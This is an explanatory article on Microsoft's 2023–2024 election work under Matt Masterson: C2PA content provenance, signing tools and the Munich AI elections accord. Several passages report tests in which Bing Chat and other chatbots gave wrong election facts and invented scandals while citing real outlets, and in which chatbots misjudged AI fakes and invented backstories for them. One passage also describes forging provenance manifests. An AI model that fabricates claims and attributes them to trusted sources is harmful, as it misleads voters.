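# Matt Masterson and Microsoft's work on AI deepfakes and content provenance in the 2024 elections

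## Masterson's post at Microsoft and his 2023 statement to the Senate

Matt Masterson is a former US election official who was Director of Information Integrity at Microsoft as the company prepared for the 2024 elections. He began on the staff of the Ohio Secretary of State, where he oversaw the certification of voting systems and helped develop online voter registration. From December 2014 to March 2018 he was a commissioner of the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that helps states run elections, and he chaired it in 2017–2018. He then worked on election security as Senior Cybersecurity Advisor at the Department of Homeland Security. A short biography, *Matthew Masterson*, places him in the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A second biography, *Matt Masterson*, last edited in September 2023, adds a law degree from the University of Dayton. Both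 list a non-resident fellowship at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms.

Microsoft hired Masterson in January 2022, according to *How a Microsoft Hire Helped Create DHS's 'Disinformation Governance Board'* (2024), an article by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy site hostile to his government work. The site still listed him under his Microsoft title on 30 December 2024. It is unclear whether he holds the post in 2026, and the organization around it has changed. Early in 2026, Dave Leichtman, Microsoft's Senior Director of Global Elections, described a "societal resilience" team of about seven people on the Observations podcast *Tech and Democracy*. The team's work included information integrity, but Leichtman said he was the only member who worked solely on elections.

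In 2023 Masterson was on the team for Democracy Forward, Microsoft's program for elections, journalism and civic life. Aspen Digital's *Ginny Badanes*, a profile of the program's head, describes its work as protecting elections, parties, campaigns and non-profits from cyberattack, countering influence operations, and supporting newsrooms and media literacy. The program was part of a larger organization, Technology for Fundamental Rights, whose corporate vice president was Teresa Hutson. Microsoft's list of its election posts names Hutson, company president Brad Smith, or both on each post from November 2023 to May 2024.

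A deepfake is a video, sound recording or image that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Leichtman uses the word more narrowly, for fakes made to deceive. He leaves out, for example, the AI videos that Imran Khan's staff made during Pakistan's 2024 election from speeches Khan had sent them from prison. Provenance is the record of where a media file came from and how it has been changed. Microsoft co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open technical standard for attaching signed provenance records, called Content Credentials, to a file.

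### The statement of 8 November 2023

The fullest text under Masterson's own name is *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI* (2023), a written statement for the AI Insight Forum on elections and democracy. The forum was one of a series of meetings on AI that Chuck Schumer, then Senate Majority Leader, convened in 2023. Masterson introduces himself in the first person, then writes almost entirely as "we" and "Microsoft". The public record does not show who else helped draft the statement. He groups the risks and opportunities into three areas: the provenance of video and images, the integrity of voting information, and AI-assisted cybersecurity.

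Masterson acknowledges that people have doctored photographs for as long as photographs have existed. By 2023, however, it took less skill because image generators and face-swapping software had become widely accessible, and he expected foreign adversaries to use them against candidates in particular. He proposes three remedies. Industry and government should agree on one provenance standard, for which Microsoft recommends C2PA's. Companies that offer image generators should disclose the origin of what their tools produce. Candidates should have recourse when someone uses AI to fake their likeness to deceive the public during a campaign, though he does not specify what kind, such as a lawsuit or a takedown procedure.

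Under the first remedy, campaigns mark their own content instead of taking the usual approach of hunting for fakes. Masterson writes that this lets consumers "reject that which is not" authentic. A campaign can sign everything it publishes, whereas nobody can inspect every fake. But rejecting unsigned content requires more than a standard. Campaigns would have to sign nearly everything they publish, and voters would have to look for the mark and notice when it is missing. Even then, voters would reject some genuine material. A bystander's phone video of a candidate's blunder, for example, would have no campaign signature, and the campaign would have little reason to add one. A signature can show only that a file came from a given campaign and that nobody has altered it since.

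The second remedy is to mark synthetic content, which covers only tools whose makers cooperate. Masterson reports that Microsoft, his own employer, was attaching Content Credentials to every picture from its Bing Image Creator, and he calls this a "baseline responsibility" for the industry. Microsoft had a large stake in that industry. Insurance Journal noted that week that the company had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, maker of the image generator Dall-E.

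Masterson discusses two dangers under voting information. The first is that foreign operations deliberately mislead voters about the process or sow doubt about the people who run it. He proposes exposing these operations early, as governments and companies did in the weeks around Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when they published what they knew of Russian plans and narratives. He credits this with limiting the reach of the Russian operations but gives no measurement. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks influence operations by foreign states, was using AI to help its analysts expose operations early for the 2024 elections. The second danger is that chatbots accidentally get election facts wrong.

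The cybersecurity part is the most optimistic, and in places it reads like a product list. Masterson cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft had discovered inside critical infrastructure in the United States and Guam, as a sign of what election offices might face. He argues that AI favors defenders because it can quickly spot anomalies and block malware, as Microsoft had done when Russia attacked a Ukrainian shipping company. He gives part of one sentence to the possibility that attackers might use AI to write better phishing emails or malware. He points campaigns and election authorities to AccountGuard, a free security service that includes hardware login keys, and also points campaigns to M365 for Campaigns, a discounted version of Microsoft's office software.

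### The five commitments of the day before

One day earlier, Microsoft had published five election commitments in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*, signed by Smith and Hutson (2023). The two texts clearly share drafting. Both state that voters have a right to "transparent and authoritative information", both call for candidates to be able to assert what comes from their campaign, and both end with nearly the same sentence, that no single company can guarantee a free and fair election. It is not public who wrote these passages first. The texts' concrete offers differ more than the shared language suggests.

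| Commitment by Smith and Hutson | Counterpart in Masterson's statement |
| --- | --- |
| Content Credentials as a Service, a tool for signing images and videos, open to political campaigns first, from spring 2024 | Recommends the C2PA standard; does not mention the tool |
| A Campaign Success Team to advise campaigns on AI and security | Describes AccountGuard and M365 for Campaigns; does not mention the team |
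| An Election Communications Hub through which election authorities can reach Microsoft's security staff before a vote | None |
| Support for new laws, beginning with the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Asks for recourse for candidates; names no bill |
| Authoritative election information on Bing, with partners such as the National Association of State Election Directors, and regular MTAC reports | Promises to send voters to their state's election site first; describes MTAC's work but names no partners for Bing |

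Surprisingly, Masterson's statement to the Senate does not mention a bill that Microsoft had just endorsed. The bill, by Senators Klobuchar, Collins, Hawley and Coons, would ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms. No public source explains the omission, which may mean only that different people handled the statement and the endorsement.

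Unlike Smith and Hutson, Masterson says that the makers of image generators have a duty to disclose, and he concedes that a chatbot may misinform voters without anyone intending it. Smith and Hutson also expect less of provenance than he does. They write that a signature lets a campaign claim its own material and shows whether anyone has tampered with it, but they do not suggest that voters should reject unsigned material.

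### Whether visible sources protect voters

Masterson's remedy for chatbot errors was grounding, in which the system searches the web and then writes its reply from the results. Bing Chat, which Microsoft renamed Copilot that autumn, worked this way. He told the senators that a "key advantage" is that "the voter can see the source of the information provided" and can click through to it.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European non-profits that investigate algorithms, had already tested this in *Generative AI and elections* (2023), which covered the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held in October 2023. With help from political scientists and journalists, the two groups wrote 3,515 questions about candidates, polls, party positions and how to vote. Bing's defenses against automated access limited them to 867, which they put to the chatbot, many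 of them repeatedly, between 21 August and 2 October. They used its default setting and browsers that imitated local users. Thirteen coders classified 1,374 of the 5,759 conversations collected. They found a factual error in 420 answers (31 percent), evasion in 538 (39 percent) and neither in 416 (30 percent). The errors included wrong election dates, candidates who had retired and invented scandals. Answers did not improve as the elections approached.

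That rate may not apply to American voters. Some questions were likely to cause errors, such as a request to explain the corruption allegations against a politician who faced none. The error rate was also much lower in English than in German, at 20 percent compared with 37 percent, and just over half of the English answers were fully accurate. Still, a 20 percent error rate is high for voters who want to know who is on the ballot.

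The citations matter more to Masterson's argument than the error rate. Bing Chat often credited false figures to outlets that had published the right ones. Its wrong answers repeatedly cited SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster, and ch.ch, the Swiss authorities' own portal. AlgorithmWatch's interim findings give an example from 12 September, when the chatbot put the Freie Wähler, a Bavarian party, at 4 percent in the polls, although that day's forecasts ran from 12 to 17 percent. In another case, it made up a story about lobbying money paid to a Swiss member of parliament and listed five links underneath, including one to her own website. The advantage Masterson described was real for voters who opened such links, because they could have discovered the mistake. But for those who didn't, a false claim attributed to a public broadcaster is arguably worse than one with no source.

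Microsoft's German office received the interim findings in early October, a month before the Senate statement. It replied that it had made "significant improvements", that the chatbot now based its answers on the top search results, and that it had corrected some of the examples. The company also advised users to choose the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, though "Balanced" remained the default. The researchers then repeated the questions they had shown Microsoft and added 14 it had not seen. Poll figures had improved and the chatbot no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels, but it still invented scandals in two of three attempts. On 13 November, five days after Masterson's statement, it still wrongly reported that a major Swiss party had no candidates in some cantons, and linked to a source that contradicted this. The retest was small and exploratory, but it suggests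 that Microsoft had corrected individual answers without fixing the underlying cause.

Masterson mentions no outside test of Bing Chat, and the record does not show whether he knew of this one. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics complained that the November commitments addressed other people's misuse of AI but not the errors of Microsoft's own products. That is a fair criticism of Smith and Hutson. Masterson did raise accidental errors, but he attributed them to tools that lack up-to-date information, and the chatbot in the study used a search engine.

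Later evidence is more favorable to chatbots, though it concerns foreign propaganda rather than ballots and polling dates. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and that Smith and Hutson had named as an existing partner. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots, including Copilot, 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, which gives Masterson some support. Bing's AI summaries, the short answers above its search results, failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Microsoft replied that its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users "to review sources for accuracy", the same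 argument Masterson made in 2023. The failed queries that NPR passed on no longer produce a summary.

Checking a source does not help if the source is fake. NewsGuard found that Copilot, when asked in Mandarin about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, repeated a false figure and cited AmigoNews.net, one of a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

In the first hours of a false story, there may be no good source to find. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, and the analysis company Graphika linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence group. The next morning, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Copilot and Google's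 Gemini and AI Overview repeated the false claim, Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November. On 21 October, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) carried a denial from the real man the video supposedly showed. Brandt calls the gap before such rebuttals appear a data void and wants chatbots to warn users when little information is available.

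Microsoft did not answer NewsGuard's request for comment. In a September post on the midterms, it had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context". The Talarico video also falls outside most of what Masterson proposed in 2023. It attributed its words to a supposed former student and did not fake the candidate's likeness, so it would not have been covered by campaigns signing their own videos or by recourse for candidates whose likenesses are faked.

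## The provenance tools offered to campaigns and how they worked

Masterson recommended the C2PA standard to the Senate. Campaigns need software to sign content under it, and Microsoft supplied some in 2024. The tool that Smith and Hutson had announced as Content Credentials as a Service, and credited to Microsoft's Azure engineers, became one of the company's three Content Integrity tools. No public source shows whether Masterson helped design any of them.

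### The three tools and who could use them

Microsoft's *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections*, a post of 22 April 2024, describes three tools. Campaigns, newsrooms and election offices could sign existing files in a private web app. They could also record new pictures, video and sound with a phone camera app, which Microsoft developed with the authentication company Truepic. Anyone could check a file for credentials on a public website. The tools grew out of a prototype from the war in Ukraine, according to Ho in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a feature Microsoft published in October 2024. Ukrainian photographers were documenting damage to cultural sites and needed to show that their pictures were real.

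The web app signs a finished file, so its signature shows who published a photo but not how the photo was made. The camera app adds credentials "at the instant of capture", as Truepic puts it, so it can also record which phone took the picture and when.

US campaigns got access first. In its April post, Microsoft opened the tools to parties and campaigns in the EU and to news organizations around the world, and British parties could apply too. In a letter to Senator Mark Warner, probably from May 2024, Microsoft said that election authorities had the same access as parties. Microsoft widened access sooner than suggested by an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Offering to Help U.S. Politicians Crack Down on Deepfakes* (2023), who said other groups might have to wait until after the US elections. The tools were free through 2024 but in private preview, so parties and newsrooms had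 to request them. In *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, Smith (2024) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the camera app ran on both Android and Apple phones by 18 September 2024, 48 days before the vote.

### How signing and checking work

Suppose a campaign photographs its candidate at a rally and signs the picture. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out the parts of the record. The process runs roughly as follows:

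1. The software computes a hash of the photo, a short string of characters that depends on every byte of the image. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one.
2. The software writes a series of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. They can cover who made the photo, when, on what device, with what edits and whether with AI. The hash goes in as well, which ties the statements to this picture and no other.
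3. The software lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. A certificate links the matching public key to the signer's name. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, as Microsoft notes, the type that also identifies secure websites.
4. The software bundles the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds it in the image file.

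When a viewer checks a photo, the software finds the manifest, tests the signature with the public key, and verifies that the certificate is valid and comes from a trusted issuer. It then recomputes the photo's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. Anyone who edits the photo can compute a new hash, but putting it into the manifest changes the claim, so the old signature no longer matches. Creating a new signature in the campaign's name would require the campaign's private key. None of these steps analyzes what the photo shows.

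### Why this is not a watermark

Masterson called Content Credentials a "digital watermark standard" in his Senate statement. Smith and Hutson wrote of "digital watermarking credentials", though they then defined these as metadata. Much of the press followed their wording. Bloomberg wrote of "so-called watermark credentials", and Silicon Republic's *Meta and Microsoft move to protect elections from AI* (2023) reported that Microsoft was developing a watermarking service.

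A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself, such as a visible logo or tiny changes to the pixels that only a detector can find. Signed metadata, called a manifest, is stored in the file alongside the picture. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file, so a robust watermark can survive but the manifest is lost. However, a manifest can hold a detailed history and reveal the smallest change, while a watermark usually holds a short code and its detector can make mistakes.

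Smith and Hutson promised that credentials "travel with" the content and create a permanent record wherever someone publishes it. Credentials stored as metadata do this only if every website and app along the way preserves the manifest. One reason Ho gives for using Content Credentials is that captions and attribution often disappear when people share content, but the credentials can disappear in the same way.

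Later versions of the standard, numbered 2.x, combine the two methods in what C2PA calls durable Content Credentials. ImgKey's *C2PA overview*, an anonymous technical guide, distinguishes a "hard binding", which is the hash, from a "soft binding", which is a watermark or a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks. If a platform strips the manifest, a checker can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up a stored copy. Version 1.1 of the standard already had a section on soft bindings.

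A manifest that a checker recovers through a watermark proves less than an intact one, because the watermark survives changes to the picture and finding it does not show that the picture is unaltered. To check for changes, a viewer would have to compare the picture with the original, for example with the thumbnail that C2PA includes in its example of a signed photograph. Microsoft's 2024 descriptions of the Content Integrity tools mention signed metadata but no watermark as a backup. By 2026 the company was advising publishers to combine secure provenance with watermarking, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft study highlights role of media provenance in tackling digital deception*.

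### One rally photo, four outcomes

The table shows the rally photo's path to a voter who uploads it to the checking site, and also includes a fake of the same rally. The scenario assumes signed metadata without a watermark.

| What happened | What the check finds | What the voter learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The signed file arrives untouched | A valid signature and a matching hash | The campaign's key signed this exact picture |
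| Someone alters the picture but leaves the manifest in place | A hash that no longer matches | The picture has changed since the campaign signed it |
| A platform strips the metadata, or someone posts a screenshot | No credentials | Nothing about who made it |
| Someone makes a deepfake of the rally and never signs it | No credentials | Nothing about who made it |

A forger can avoid the check for alterations by taking a screenshot of the altered picture, because the check then finds no credentials instead of a mismatch. It is more likely to catch people who were not trying to hide anything, such as a local newspaper that crops the photo in software that does not support the standard. Microsoft said viewers could see the editing history from the moment of signing, but that history includes only edits made in software that records them. For other edits, the hash shows that something changed,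 but not whether someone cropped the photo or altered the candidate's face.

How much a voter can infer from missing credentials depends on how often genuine photos lose them. In a hypothetical example, a campaign signs 100 photos, and 70 lose their metadata as people share them. The checking site can verify the remaining 30 but cannot distinguish the other 70 from fakes. If ten deepfakes of the candidate also circulate, 70 of the 80 pictures without credentials are genuine. A voter who rejected every picture without credentials, as Masterson had suggested consumers could, would avoid all ten fakes but also reject 70 real photos.

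In general, if a campaign signs *N* photos, a fraction *p* lose their credentials and *F* unsigned fakes circulate, the fakes make up *F* / (*F* + *pN*) of the pictures without credentials. With the invented numbers above, that is one in eight. If only one photo in 100 lost its credentials, ten of the 11 pictures without them would be fake, and a missing credential would be good grounds for suspicion. Photos that nobody signed, such as those from people in the crowd, lower the share of fakes. Microsoft does not appear to have published figures on how often credentials are lost.

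Credentials are more useful for defending a real picture. Truepic hoped they would limit the "liar's dividend", the advantage that deepfakes give to people who dismiss authentic images as fake. If an opponent claims that AI generated the crowd in a rally photo, the campaign can publish the original file with its signature and time of capture, even if other copies have lost their metadata. A newspaper can do the same with a signed photo that a candidate wants to disown, which partly answers the objection that campaigns will sign only what flatters them.

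### Whether viewers can be "certain"

In the April 2024 post, Microsoft said that people who see valid Content Credentials can be "certain" that the newsroom, campaign or party released the content. The cryptography shows only that someone with a particular private key signed the file. To conclude that a campaign released it, a viewer also has to assume that nobody stole the key and that whoever issued the certificate checked the campaign's identity.

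The viewer also depends on which signers the checker trusts. According to ImgKey, the specification leaves the definition of a trusted signer to a separate C2PA Trust List. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes an attack in which someone generates an image with AI, removes its watermark and manifest, and attaches a forged manifest that appears to come from a camera. Without a reliable list of trusted signers, a checker would pass the image as authentic.

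Microsoft's pilot was less exposed to this than an open system because organizations had to ask for access. But its announcements do not explain whether each campaign had its own certificate or Microsoft signed on its behalf. If Microsoft signed, the campaign's name in the record was only as reliable as Microsoft's vetting. Truepic described its app as running on "a vetted and secure mobile phone", but The Decoder reports that Microsoft's later research found local devices to be the weak link, with fully trustworthy results only when people create and sign media in a secure cloud environment.

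"Certain" was therefore too strong. A valid signature from a campaign in the pilot was still good evidence of who had released a file, but it didn't show that the content was true, because a campaign can sign a misleading crop, a staged scene or an AI-generated picture. Jessica Young, who worked on provenance policy at Microsoft, described the aim more carefully in Ho's article: "Our approach is not to tell consumers what content is trustworthy". She wanted to give them context instead.

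The April post also says that credentials alone are "not a panacea" for deepfakes. This is consistent with the promise of certainty, which covers files with valid credentials, because most deepfakes have none. But it is a reason not to treat missing credentials as a warning. Andrew Jenks, Microsoft's director of Media Provenance and the chair of C2PA, was closer to Masterson's view. He told Ho that as provenance information becomes easier to look up, people may become more skeptical of material without it.

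By February 2026, Microsoft was more cautious, reporting in *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* that no single method can prevent digital deception. The study also considered attacks that make a real photo look fake. According to The Decoder, the study recommends showing viewers exactly where someone changed a picture, along with a preview of the original.

### A faked voice on the phone

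In January 2024, before the state's primary, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI-generated copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. On a panel in Munich the next month, Smith used the calls as his example of a deceptive deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Voters beware*.

Microsoft's tools could sign audio, but they would not have helped these voters even if Biden's campaign had signed every recording it made. An ordinary phone call transmits only sound, without a file or manifest, so voters had no icon to click and nothing to upload. A genuine call from Biden would also have arrived without credentials. Someone who recorded the fake call and uploaded it to the checking site would have learned only that it had no credentials, which is true of almost any recording of a phone call.

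A watermark from the maker of the voice generator might have survived the phone line, but it would have helped only if the company had added one and the voter's phone could detect it. In February 2024, Mozilla researcher Ramak Molavi Vasse'i said watermarks and labels showed promise but were "not enough" against undisclosed synthetic content, as the Washington Examiner's *Digital detection tools struggle to identify AI-generated content, Mozilla analysis finds* reports. For a call like this one, a quick denial from the campaign or election officials was probably more useful than checking a file.

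### Uptake and what came after 2024

Microsoft published no count of the campaigns that used the tools. Bloomberg had called uptake "unclear" at the outset and noted that the company had also offered politicians a way to authenticate their content in 2020. Senator Warner later asked Microsoft how it had worked with candidates and election officials on using content credentials. Hutson, who signed the reply, described briefings and the tools on offer but gave no number of users. In testimony that September, Smith gave figures for training and advertising but none for signing. Ho came closest to giving a figure on 3 October 2024, saying that "several" political, elections and media organizations were using the tools. That suggests modest uptake, although campaigns may have asked Microsoft not to discuss their work.

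More signing would have done little unless voters could see the metadata, which is invisible on its own. To see it, they needed the checking site, a browser extension that Microsoft also offered, or a platform that displayed an icon. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had begun displaying one in its feed by the time of Hutson's letter, and Microsoft was testing a display in Word by September, but not many voters come across campaign videos in either place.

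The free preview of the tools was due to run to the end of 2024. Microsoft does not appear to have announced an extension, a replacement or a closure, so it is unclear what happened to the tools after that. It is also unclear which platforms display Content Credentials in 2026. LinkedIn is the only social network Microsoft named in 2024.

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, goes further than the pilot by requiring AI companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. In 2025, lawmakers extended the act to large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). On 30 September 2026, California removed an exemption for AI systems with fewer than a million users.

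Early compliance was poor. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own generator.

### Chatbots as checkers in 2026

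Few voters are likely to visit a special website to inspect a photo, but many now ask a chatbot. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested chatbots' answers between February and August 2026. The researchers had AI tools produce false election material, such as a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, then asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. Most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

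Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at this. Some invented a backstory for a fake, linking it to a real event or crediting a real photographer. Neither Ahmed nor Norden gives error rates for individual chatbots, but NewsGuard measured some in January 2026 using videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. Grok failed to identify videos without a watermark as AI-generated 95 percent of the time, OpenAI's own ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent.

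The Brennan Center repeated its test after the California law took effect, when new images were supposed to contain provenance data. The chatbots still did badly because, according to the summary of Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026), most of them did not check for the labels. Norden named one exception, Google's Gemini, which had started to read the metadata and did better as a result. When Gemini found no metadata, it said so and told the user to look for other evidence, which is the right answer for both a photo stripped of its metadata and a deepfake that never had credentials.

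Gemini put a visible watermark on the images it made for the Brennan Center in the spring, but not when the Center repeated its requests in October. A voter who saw one of the October images would have to rely on software that could read the hidden data in it. Norden noted that the California law does not require companies to mark images in a form that other companies' tools can read, so ChatGPT may not detect Gemini's mark. He wants a common standard, as Masterson did in 2023.

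## Microsoft's commitments under the Munich accord and what it reported

Twenty companies announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They agreed on common promises about election deepfakes, but not on a common standard for marking them. Some signatories, such as OpenAI and Stability AI, made AI generators, and others, such as TikTok and X, ran platforms where fakes spread. Microsoft did both, and its subsidiary LinkedIn signed separately. The conference now lists 27 signatories, including GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software code.

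### What the companies signed

The conference published the text as *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). The accord covers convincing audio, video and images made with AI that misrepresent the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders", or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The definition leaves out written text, so the accord did not apply to the chatbot errors that Masterson had acknowledged to the Senate three months earlier. The signatories also excluded research models and tools meant mainly for businesses.

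The accord's signatories left out "cheapfakes", forgeries made without AI, while conceding that these can serve the same purposes. *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), published by the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center that April, reported that AI content from foreign states had rarely reached many people and had deceived audiences in only a few cases. Simple forgeries of the kind the accord excluded, such as invented news stories carrying a real outlet's logo, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the center had assessed.

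Many of the accord's eight commitments are weakly worded. The companies committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their platforms, so a platform could keep that promise by trying, even if it found no deepfakes. They also committed to "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to AI-generated media, "as appropriate". Several lists of measures begin with "this might include" or "for instance". The promise to assess AI models for election risks is one of the plainest. All eight commitments applied only "through 2024".

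### Masterson's part

According to the Threat Analysis Center's report, the Democracy Forward team led Microsoft's commitments under the accord. Masterson belonged to that team, but no public document shows that he negotiated the accord, drafted any of it or decided what Microsoft would promise. Smith spoke for the company in Munich, Teresa Hutson signed its reply to the Senate, and Microsoft's September 2024 progress report has no named author.

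Masterson's part in the later reporting is clearer. In December 2024 Abdiaziz Ahmed, a technology policy strategist at the Brennan Center, asked him for a statement on Microsoft's progress. The Brennan Center (2025) released their emails along with other companies' replies. Masterson wrote that he was consulting colleagues, proposed a call, and asked for more time "to get everyone's inputs". He sent the answer under his own name on 22 January 2025. Because he had collected material from others and wrote as "we", the reply does not show which projects he ran himself.

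### What Microsoft promised and what it reported

Smith set out the company's plans on the day of the signing, in Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024). He promised a web page where candidates could report deepfakes, a published policy on deceptive election content, and an appeals process for users whose posts Microsoft had removed by mistake. He also promised an annual transparency report with data on how the company applied its policies.

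On 14 May Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Intelligence Committee, pressed the signatories to follow through with concrete measures, according to his press release, which the Falls Church News-Press published as *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024). Hutson answered Warner's questions on Microsoft's behalf. In September many signatories, including Microsoft, posted short accounts in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). The table compares the commitments with Hutson's answers and Microsoft's September account. Its last row also draws on Masterson's January 2025 reply.

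| Commitment | What Microsoft reported | What the report measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develop technology such as signed metadata or watermarks | Content Credentials on AI-generated images; the signing and checking tools | Activity |
| Assess AI models for election risks | Guardrails against deceptive content about candidates, but no assessment | Nothing on assessment |
| Seek to detect deceptive content on its platforms | LinkedIn labels, detection models, support for TrueMedia, a reporting portal | Activity; no count of fakes found |
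| Seek to address the content it detects | A policy banning deceptive AI election content | Activity; no count of removals |
| Share practices and tools with other companies | Work with Truepic and TrueMedia, grants to industry bodies | Activity |
| Be open with the public about its response | Published policies | Activity; no enforcement data |
| Consult civil society and experts | Briefings for election officials, an exercise on deceptive AI in Arizona | Activity |
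| Foster public awareness | The fund with OpenAI, training sessions, "Check. Recheck. Vote." | Activity and audience size; visits to official election websites come closest to an effect on voters |

Microsoft's most concrete claim, which Hutson made to Warner, was that it attached Content Credentials to every image from Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot. It also added them in Azure OpenAI, its service for business customers, which was more than the accord required. Smith had written in February that signed metadata was not enough by itself and that it was important to add other methods, such as an invisible watermark, but Hutson did not mention a watermark.

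Masterson wrote that LinkedIn had become the first major platform to display Content Credentials. TikTok had said on the accord's website that it was the first social media platform to begin implementing them. The two companies may have meant different things, since TikTok read the credentials to apply its own label to AI content.

Masterson also reported that Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, had recently announced he was using Content Credentials to show voters which information came from his office. Masterson called this a first for a chief election official. If "recently" means after the November vote, no chief election official used them this way during the election for which Microsoft offered its tools.

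#### Detection and removal

Hutson described a LinkedIn model that distinguishes real profile photos from AI-generated ones. The model helps more against fake accounts than against deepfakes of candidates. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab built broader models to recognize synthetic or altered media and trained them on what the September update calls a "vast dataset". In its reports under the accord, Microsoft did not publish an error rate for the models or the number of fakes they found.

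Microsoft also supported TrueMedia, a non-profit that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had set up to give governments, journalists and civil society free tools for checking images and videos. From April 2024 it provided detection software, data and staff. TrueMedia, which had also signed the accord, announced on 7 January 2025 that it would close its detector and release the technology as open source. It ceased operations a week later, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The service had run through the US election, but journalists covering later votes would have to find another tool or run the code themselves. Masterson did not mention TrueMedia in the reply he sent eight days after it closed.

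The reporting portal opened on the day of the signing. It let candidates report deepfakes of themselves and users report AI-generated falsehoods about voting. It covered only Microsoft's own services, such as LinkedIn and Bing, so candidates had to report deepfakes on Facebook or X to those companies. In September Microsoft said that the portal let it respond "rapidly", but it did not support this claim with the number of reports, the share it upheld or the time it took to act.

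Hutson quoted the policy that Smith had promised, which bans creating or spreading AI content that deceptively fakes candidates. Neither she nor the September update mentioned the appeals process or the transparency report. GitHub came closest to reporting enforcement. It changed its rules in April 2024 and by September had acted against projects designed to create abusive synthetic media, including disinformation, but it did not say how many either.

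Warner had also asked whether Microsoft would join a common database of prohibited content. Such databases hold digital fingerprints of known files, so that one platform can recognize what another has found. Hutson did not say yes or no. She pointed to existing databases for child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, and wrote that they depend on clear, shared definitions of harm. Her caution is understandable, because the same clip can be satire in one post and deception in another. But the signatories had just agreed on a definition of deceptive election content, and Smith had promised to share information about the deepfakes Microsoft detected.

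### The fund and the awareness campaign

In May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint Societal Resilience Fund, which OpenAI said was worth $2 million. It paid for AI education at four organizations: Older Adults Technology Services, part of the American seniors' group AARP; International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports elections; the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition; and C2PA, which Microsoft had co-founded.

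Masterson's reply has the most detail on the results. The seniors' program trained 93 partner organizations to teach others and distributed a guide among the 500,000 people it serves. International IDEA trained the national election bodies of 26 countries in Asia, the Pacific and the Balkans. The Partnership on AI published ten case studies on synthetic media. The human rights group WITNESS used a separate Microsoft grant to train journalists and fact-checkers before elections in Ghana, Georgia and Venezuela.

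Some of this work came too late for the 2024 elections. C2PA's new learning materials were due in February 2025, and International IDEA planned to train officials from about 40 more countries in the first half of that year. The projects may well have been useful, but they provide little evidence of how well the accord protected voters in 2024.

The "Check. Recheck. Vote." campaign began in all 27 EU countries before the European Parliament election of June 2024, then ran in Britain, France and the United States. Its advertisements warned voters about deepfakes and directed them to official voting information. An online quiz let people test whether they could tell real pictures from AI-generated ones.

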